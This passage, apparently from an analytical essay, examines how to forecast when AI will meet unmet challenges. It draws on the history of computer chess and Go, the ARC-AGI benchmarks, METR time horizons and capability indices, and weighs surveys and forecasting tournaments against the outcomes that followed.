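| Year | Program | Rating | Expected score against a 2,800 player |
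|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,450 | 0.04% |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,050 | 1.3% |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 | 4% |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 | 19% |

None of these programs had a realistic chance of beating the champion in a match, so the last column hardly changes for 16 years. The ratings rose by about 50 points a year throughout.

In 1980, a forecaster could have drawn a line through the ratings of the first two programs, which rises by about 55 points a year and reaches 2,800 in 1992. American ratings ran up to 100 points higher than international ones, and correcting for that moves the date to about 1994. If the pace could be a third faster or slower, the range is 1988 to 2001. The same exercise in 1990, using Mac Hack and Deep Thought, gives 1993 to 1995, with a range of 1992 to 1998.

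The actual date, 1997, is within both ranges but later than both central estimates. The width of a third either way was chosen with hindsight, but people made similar estimates at the time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later said that in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he had used a gain of about 45 points a year and arrived at 1998.

Extrapolating the ratings gave a slightly early date, partly because ratings from ordinary tournaments overstate how well a program will do against a strong player who has prepared for it. The trend pointed to programs passing Levy's level around 1984, but that year he beat Cray Blitz 4–0 by steering for quiet positions. He lost to Deep Thought by the same score in 1989.

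The trend held for thirty years mainly because computers kept getting faster. Peterson (1997) explains that early programmers had little success imitating human judgement, then found that checking enormous numbers of moves worked better. From then on, faster computers meant stronger play, so anyone who expected computers to keep getting faster had good reason to expect the ratings to keep rising.

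### Computer Go

Go had ratings too, but the trend failed there. Peterson reports that at an exhibition of game programs in the summer of 1997, the Go program was the farthest from championship level. That July, George Johnson's New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted a prediction that people still repeat: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". The prediction came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed the game, and was not the considered estimate of someone who built Go programs.

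Go programs improved quickly after 2006, when programmers began to judge positions by playing out many random games from them. Rémi Coulom, the programmer who introduced this approach, told Wired in May 2014 that a machine might win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", but said he didn't like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan (an amateur rank) a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

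Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. In its Nature paper, DeepMind called the first win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

Any extrapolation from the handicaps that Go programs needed to beat professionals would have been unreliable. MoGo won with a head start of nine stones in August 2008, Zen won with four in March 2012, and Crazy Stone won with four again in March 2014. A line through the first two wins reaches zero in early 2015, a line through the first and last reaches it in late 2018, and a line through the last two never reaches it. The first win without a handicap came within that range, but a forecaster in 2014 had no way to know which line to trust, and the most recent results looked like a plateau.

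AlphaGo then rose far above the trend. On the rating scale in DeepMind's paper, Crazy Stone was rated about 1,930 and AlphaGo, running on a single machine, about 2,890. AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to choose promising moves and judge positions. The earlier ratings were for programs that used a different method, so they could not show how strong programs would become with the new one.

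One early sign came in December 2014, when a team that included DeepMind researchers reported a network that correctly predicted an expert's move 55% of the time. Without searching ahead, it won 97% of its games against an older program. A forecaster who followed that measure instead of the ratings of finished programs would have had ten months' warning, though few people outside the field would have known to follow it.

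### ARC-AGI

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which he considered a better definition of intelligence than skill at any fixed task.

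By Chollet's account, language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. He concluded that they mostly retrieve memorised patterns and can't adapt to unfamiliar problems. When he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, with a grand prize for a score of 85%, they said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that the field needed new ideas.

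Six months later OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7%. A version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. Chollet called the improvement a surprising and important leap.

He had been right about the method. Models that answered without long reasoning still did badly, and the large GPT-4.5 scored at or near 0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. But the low scores did not indicate that a different method was about to work. The scores of specialised programs, which rose from about 20% in 2020 to 33% in 2023 and 55% in late 2024, were a better guide to the puzzles' difficulty, but even they suggested that 85% was more than a year away.

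The grand prize stayed unclaimed because entries had to be open and run offline within a small computing budget. The 2024 contest had also closed before OpenAI announced o3. In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize reported a winning score of 24% at $0.20 a task. The best commercial systems reached 37.6% and 54%, at far higher cost.

#### A misread floor

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, scores fell back to near zero. A few weeks later, a writer on an online forum used the benchmark to argue that there would be no AGI by 2030. The writer listed a score of 0.0% for each of seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, and argued that a chart of their progress would be mostly a "flat line".

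The seven models included GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and o3-mini, which could solve hard competition mathematics. A measure that gives both the same score can't show how fast models are improving. Others in the discussion objected that the newest models had scored between 1% and 4% rather than zero, and that scores might jump within a generation or two. The writer thought such differences were too small to matter.

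The best model had scored 89.2% by June 2026 and 95.8% by November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These scores don't refute the forecast about AGI, because the forecast period doesn't end for years and the writer said from the start that a high score would show only a step towards AGI. But the flat line was no evidence for the forecast, because it would have looked the same one year before success as twenty years before.

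#### Where the series stands

ARC-AGI-3, released in late March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so an agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous, though also impressive in its way. On 2 September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95%.

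The low scores came partly from the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game when the settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. The scoring rule also lowers scores because it squares an agent's efficiency, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person to solve a level gets 1% for it.

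The set-up still affects the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. So the rise from 7.8% to nearly 100% came from both a better model and a better set-up.

| Version | Best result from any model | Best result under contest limits | Grand prize |
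|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 98.5% | About 55%, in 2024 | Never awarded; the contest moved on |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 95.8% | 91.25%, in 2026 | Won by Yi-Chia Chen, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 100%, or 81.2% with the standard software | 72.56%, in 2026 | $700,000, unclaimed |

The contest results come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the organisers plan an ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

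The computing limit delayed the prize by only months. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that fit an open 176-billion-parameter model onto four modest L4 chips, partly by storing many of its numbers in three bits each. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. For a contest like this, the score reached without a computing limit is a useful early indicator, since systems that need less computing power tend to follow.

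### A procedure

These cases suggest four steps for a forecaster who faces an unmet challenge.

1. Find a finer measure than pass or fail. It might be the share of steps a system gets right, the head start it needs, or how often it succeeds in a thousand attempts instead of one.
2. Plot the measure on a scale without a floor or ceiling. Ratings already have such a scale. For a percentage, use the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is −4.6 at 1%, 0 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%.
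3. Extrapolate with an error band. Divide the remaining distance by a slow and a fast estimate of the pace, and then widen the band in case the method changes.
4. If all the scores are zero, go back to the first step. The log-odds of zero is minus infinity, so there is nothing to plot, and the zeros are nearly uninformative about the date.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the second step can matter. By July 2026 the best score had risen from under 1% to 7.8%, against a target of 85%. In log-odds, that was a rise of at least 2.1 with 4.2 to go, so at least a third of the distance had been covered. Even if the rise took all 15 weeks since the launch, the same pace would have brought the score to 85% by early February 2027. It actually reached 85% eight weeks after the 7.8% score. The extrapolation was five months late, but a forecast of years based on the raw 7.8% would have been much further off.

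The third step is the hardest, because there's no formula for the chance that a new method will arrive. A band based on past variation in the pace of progress was wide enough for chess, but for Go it would have been too narrow unless it included both the plateau and the fast early years. A rough approach is to estimate how often the field's best systems have departed from the trend, and to give that much probability to a much earlier date. New methods can also disappoint, so the late end of the band should be somewhat wider too.

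### Time horizons

Forecasters of general AI progress have two broad substitutes for a chess rating. The better known is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI spends, which is usually several times shorter.

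METR has skilled professionals do software tasks, then runs each model six times on each task. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Doubling *h* means the model can handle tasks twice as long with the same reliability. On a logarithmic scale the measure has no ceiling, so in principle it can track progress as long as someone can supply longer tasks.

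The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and then faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts the latest models' horizon at about a working week, doubling about every 3.6 months.

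Small differences in pace greatly change longer-range forecasts. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. Starting from November 2026, those doublings would be complete in the summer of 2028 at the recent pace, or in early 2030 at the old one.

In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of this measure with an error band. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March METR's estimate for a new model was already 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecast felt much too conservative. In November the horizon was near 40 hours, about the top of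 her band. A good forecaster should see results that high about one time in five, so the outcome is consistent with her band, although her central estimate was too low.

The measure has serious weaknesses:

- Long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The 12-hour figure had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer tasks, but they warned that measurement is becoming more difficult.
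- The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary enormously.
- Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

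Fithian's result means that some of the growth that occurred while models were passing through the easy range reflected little gain in ability. It can't explain the recent speed-up, because the leading models had left that range by early 2025.

### Capability indices

The other substitute combines many benchmarks into one number. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, much as the expected result of a chess game depends on the gap between the players' ratings. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

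This avoids the floor and ceiling of any single benchmark. When a benchmark saturates, a harder one replaces it, and the index can connect the two as long as some models have middling scores on both. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report which found that Anthropic's models had improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The report gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up in capabilities. Outsiders can't fully check its broader conclusions, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

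An index point has no meaning outside the index, whereas most people can picture a task that takes a week. The index is also biased by its benchmarks, which include leaked questions and tend to test what is easy to grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

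The time horizon is more useful when the challenge resembles a long software task, and the index is more useful when it resembles an exam. Neither helps much with a problem that nobody has solved. The Riemann hypothesis had no human completion time before November 2026, so it couldn't be placed on METR's scale. An index could show only that it was harder than anything the models had managed. The best finer measure was partial progress on the mathematics, such as the bound that Claude improved in August, but judging the value of that progress required an expert.

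## Weigh the forecasts made while the challenge stood

When nobody has found a finer measure of progress, a forecaster can still look at what other people expect. AI researchers, professional forecasters and mathematicians have predicted when many open challenges would be met, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check their accuracy.

A fair test of such forecasts has to cover everything forecast for the period being checked, including the problems that are still open. Suppose a panel considers 100 problems in 2023 and gives each a 50% chance of being solved within 27 years. If the panel is exactly right and the yearly chance is constant, about seven of the problems will be solved within three years. Someone who looks only at those seven in 2026 will conclude that the panel's date was more than twenty years too late every time, because they have left out the 93 problems that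 are still open.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers that 352 of them gave in May and June 2016. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a milestone would be reached. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reached 50% for six of the 32 milestones.

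| Milestone | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Still not done in 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | Still not done in 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023, though scorers disagree |
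| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By late 2025, when DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on an earlier year's paper |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2059 | AI has proved famous conjectures, but the milestone also requires it to choose the theorems |

The researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics and somewhat too optimistic about laundry and Angry Birds, but across the whole list these errors roughly cancelled out. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander judged in 2023 that six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six later (or were overdue). Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling" and cited the history essay, which they had forecast for 2023 and AI managed that year. But he used the median answer to one version of the question.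 The survey's own method, which combines two versions, gave 2026.

Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. By Levermore's estimate, the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be reached by early 2023, and ten were. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner.

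So the researchers were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but much worse at predicting which ones. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which milestones they would be, and so gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. Levermore rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, which probably made their score a little worse than it should have been. Levermore's impression was that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

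#### The 2022 survey

Grace's team asked the same questions again between June and August 2022, and 738 researchers took part. This time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Some had already been reached before the survey. Respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus did. Questions about milestones already reached may have confused people, so ChatGPT provides a cleaner test. It came out about three months after the survey closed and met five other milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

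Alexander suspects that many respondents name a wait that sounds right for a hard but not impossible problem, and that they would name much the same wait in any year. A forecaster who always says "six years" will be right six years before the event but five and a half years off when it is six months away. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to a fixed date, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to a fixed wait. Mathematics was an exception, as the forecast date for matching the best Putnam students moved from 2051 to 2027, so the researchers had noticed that something was changing there.

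#### The 2023 survey

The next survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) took place in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It had 2,778 respondents, of whom about 250 considered each task. Those asked about solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, gave a 50% chance that AI could do it within 27 years. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than three years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so by that definition AI may have reached the milestone in 2025.

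The forecast was much too late, but a single early success is only moderate evidence against it. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within the first three, while a 50% chance within ten years implies about 19%. Success within three years therefore favours the ten-year forecast by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

In July 2025, Grace replied to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon.

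### Two wordings, seventy years apart

In all three surveys, separate groups answered the two versions of the human-level AI question mentioned earlier, one about every *task* and the other about every *occupation*. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations shouldn't be much later than the date for tasks.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
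|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates come from the journal version of the 2023 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. One possibility is that the people asked about occupations had just considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about examples made full automation seem further off. In a third approach, people estimated how much of the distance to human level their own field had covered while they worked in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave 19 years, compared with 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations.

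A subtler change in the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the other half gave the chance by a fixed year. Both questions are about the same probability curve, yet in 2023 answers to the first put human-level AI 17 years away and answers to the second put it 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of 296 researchers in 2019, found no significant change in the forecasts for human-level AI since 2016. That steadiness is weak evidence of a stable expert view, because rephrasing the question can double the predicted wait.

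### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers may lack practice at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested people with plenty of practice. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

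Four of these concerned AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what actually happened.

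| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but this assumes the outcomes were independent, and all four came largely from the same improvement in language models.

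In an earlier miss, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU in 2021. They expected about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that their forecasts were too low again in a second contest for 2023, and that AI experts' forecasts were even lower. So the experts' lead in the tournament isn't a reliable sign that experts do better than superforecasters on AI.

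Forecasters have overestimated progress in some other technologies. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. These technologies need factories, buyers and cheap power, whereas a new model can raise a benchmark score on the day it comes out.

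Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

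People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so it is little help in deciding whom to trust about the distant future.

### The Millennium question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. One early question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert said about 10%, 20% and 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that for 2040 a quarter of the experts gave around 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

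The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, explained his own answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. He looked for vague terms. "Substantially assist" meant that five specialists would agree that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. He left some room for a generous reading.
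2. He checked what "solve" meant. The question required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules impose a two-year wait after publication. An award by the end of 2027 would need a solution published by the end of 2025, so he put 2027 at 2%.
3. He looked for a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, and the problems were on average about a century old, which suggested slow progress.
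4. He considered AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks but wasn't sure they were relevant, because the Millennium problems require much longer thought. He also reminded himself that tasks people find very hard can be easy for machines.
5. He gave most weight to a statement from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Later press reports suggested Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide how seriously to take this.
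6. He imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He thought it more likely that he was underestimating AI than overestimating it.

His final forecasts were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure was about twice the median for both the experts and the other superforecasters.

Hassabis was nearly right about the date, and the press reports were nearly right about the problem, although OpenAI solved it, in September 2026. Mayland was right to take the statement seriously, but company leaders make many optimistic predictions, and someone who trusted all of them would have expected other results too early.

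The second step shows how a forecast can correctly predict how a question will resolve but still mislead readers about what AI can do. The institute can't recognise either of the 2026 solutions before 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% will then get a Brier score of 0.0004, and the median expert's 10% will get 0.01. If the question had asked for a verified proof by the end of 2027, the scores would have been 0.96 and 0.81, both very poor. Anyone who read Mayland's 2% as his view of what AI would be able to do in 2027 misunderstood it.

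Many panellists were probably forecasting a solution, not an award, because a person who applied the two-year rule could hardly have given 10% for 2027. Their 20% for 2030 may mix the two as well. If it did mean an award, the solution had to appear by the end of 2028. The 117-year half-life for conjectures gives about a 10% chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve one of the six open problems from 2026 to 2028. So the panel had already allowed for AI to speed things up, but not by nearly enough.

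### More recent forecasts

Forecasters did better in a survey of people who follow AI closely. The newsletter AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI published the results:

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
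| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

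(The second starting scores are from OpenAI's o3, announced while the survey was open.) Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Those who expected it later were about as accurate. They probably had an advantage over the forecasters in the 2022 tournament because they were looking only a year ahead and knew the recent trend.

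Forecasts can be too optimistic. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the project later raised that estimate to 75%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%.

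The expert panel kept erring in the other direction. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a hard set of programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model matched the 2030 forecast by solving five, about three more than the median expert had expected for 2026.

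A later miss is harder to attribute to a small sample. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

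In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts and found much the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

By November 2026, AI was progressing faster than even the group that wrote the fast scenario had expected, although about a year earlier the same group had been predicting too much progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. The most bullish of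 them had previously given that a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

### Daniel Litt's bet

In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that by 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, without human help. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750. By Litt's account, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), AI also had to produce the papers at a cost comparable to that of human experts.

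At those odds, the bet made sense for Litt only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose. He conceded in early August, a few days after OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics. No AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but he thought one would very soon.

He explained his mistake to Be Giant in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In 2025 the models knew more mathematics than any person, and a person with that knowledge would certainly have been doing excellent research. The models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these were easier to acquire than he had expected, and the models didn't need others, because they could compensate with the things they did far better than people.

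A common mistake in judging an unmet challenge is to list the skills a person would need, see that AI lacks several, and add up the time to acquire each one. Even if the list is right about people, a machine may have a shorter route. In computer chess, for example, searching enormous numbers of moves worked better than imitating human judgement.

### Does every unsolved problem feel equally far away?

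Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that misses like these happen because experts go by how distant a task feels, and that feeling hardly changes until someone finds the method.

Yudkowsky adds that breakthroughs depend on the best knowledge in a field, while most experts have only average knowledge. Three months before his reactor worked, Enrico Fermi knew exactly how to build it, but it probably still seemed decades away to most physicists outside the project. People recognise the signs of a coming breakthrough only afterwards, because at the time they don't know which signs matter. Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely forecast confidently more than a year or two ahead.

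The 2022 survey fits this argument well. Researchers predicted four to ten years for milestones that AI reached three months later, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them. The point about the best knowledge also fits 2026. Castelvecchi reported in June that AI still fell short of top mathematicians, and the Navier–Stokes solution came less than three months later. Hassabis, who could see his own company's work, had made a much more accurate forecast more than a year earlier.

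Other parts of the record don't fit Yudkowsky's argument. Litt changed his mind about six months before he conceded. AI researchers cut their forecast for the Putnam competition by 24 years between 2016 and 2022, well before AI matched the best students. The people who forecast benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly junior AI professionals, and their forecasts were quite accurate. In each case, forecasters could watch intermediate results, such as easier competitions or the previous year's scores. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when people have only their own sense of difficulty to go on.

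Forecasts of slow progress have also often been right. David Levy won his chess bet in 1978 and would have been right about the next ten years too. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that carbon capture would barely grow was closer than nearly all the experts. The no-change rule beat most individuals in the tournament because most hard things don't get done within a few years.

If experts are as bad at judging how far off a breakthrough is as Yudkowsky thinks, that is a reason to spread a forecast over a wider range of dates, but not by itself a reason to expect success soon. Yudkowsky suggests that the best forecasters of past breakthroughs were probably those who said success could come tomorrow or could take decades. By that standard, the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold was too low even before anyone knew the result, because it left so little room for a method they hadn't thought of.

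### How far to move a consensus forecast

No single correction works for every kind of task. Moving all the 2016 forecasts earlier or later would have made them less accurate, because the errors for writing and coding were in the opposite direction to those for robots and games. The adjustments below are rough judgements based on the record above.

| Forecast | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Experts or superforecasters on AI in mathematics, coding or exam-style tests | Double or triple the odds of success by the date |
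| Close followers of AI on a benchmark score one year ahead | None |
| Anyone on robots or other physical equipment | None, or somewhat later |
| Anyone on an official award or approval | Forecast the achievement first, then add the time the procedure takes |
| AI company leaders on their own technology | Multiply the stated wait by between one and three |

Suppose a panel gives AI a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, of meeting a mathematical challenge by 2030. Doubling those odds gives 33%, and tripling them gives 43%. The tournament suggests that a correction of this size is about right. Tripling the superforecasters' odds would have raised their average from 9.7% to 24%, almost exactly the experts' figure, and tripling the experts' odds would have raised theirs to 49%. The four outcomes are weak evidence about the exact size of the correction because they shared a cause and all went the same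 way, though they might seem to justify a larger one.

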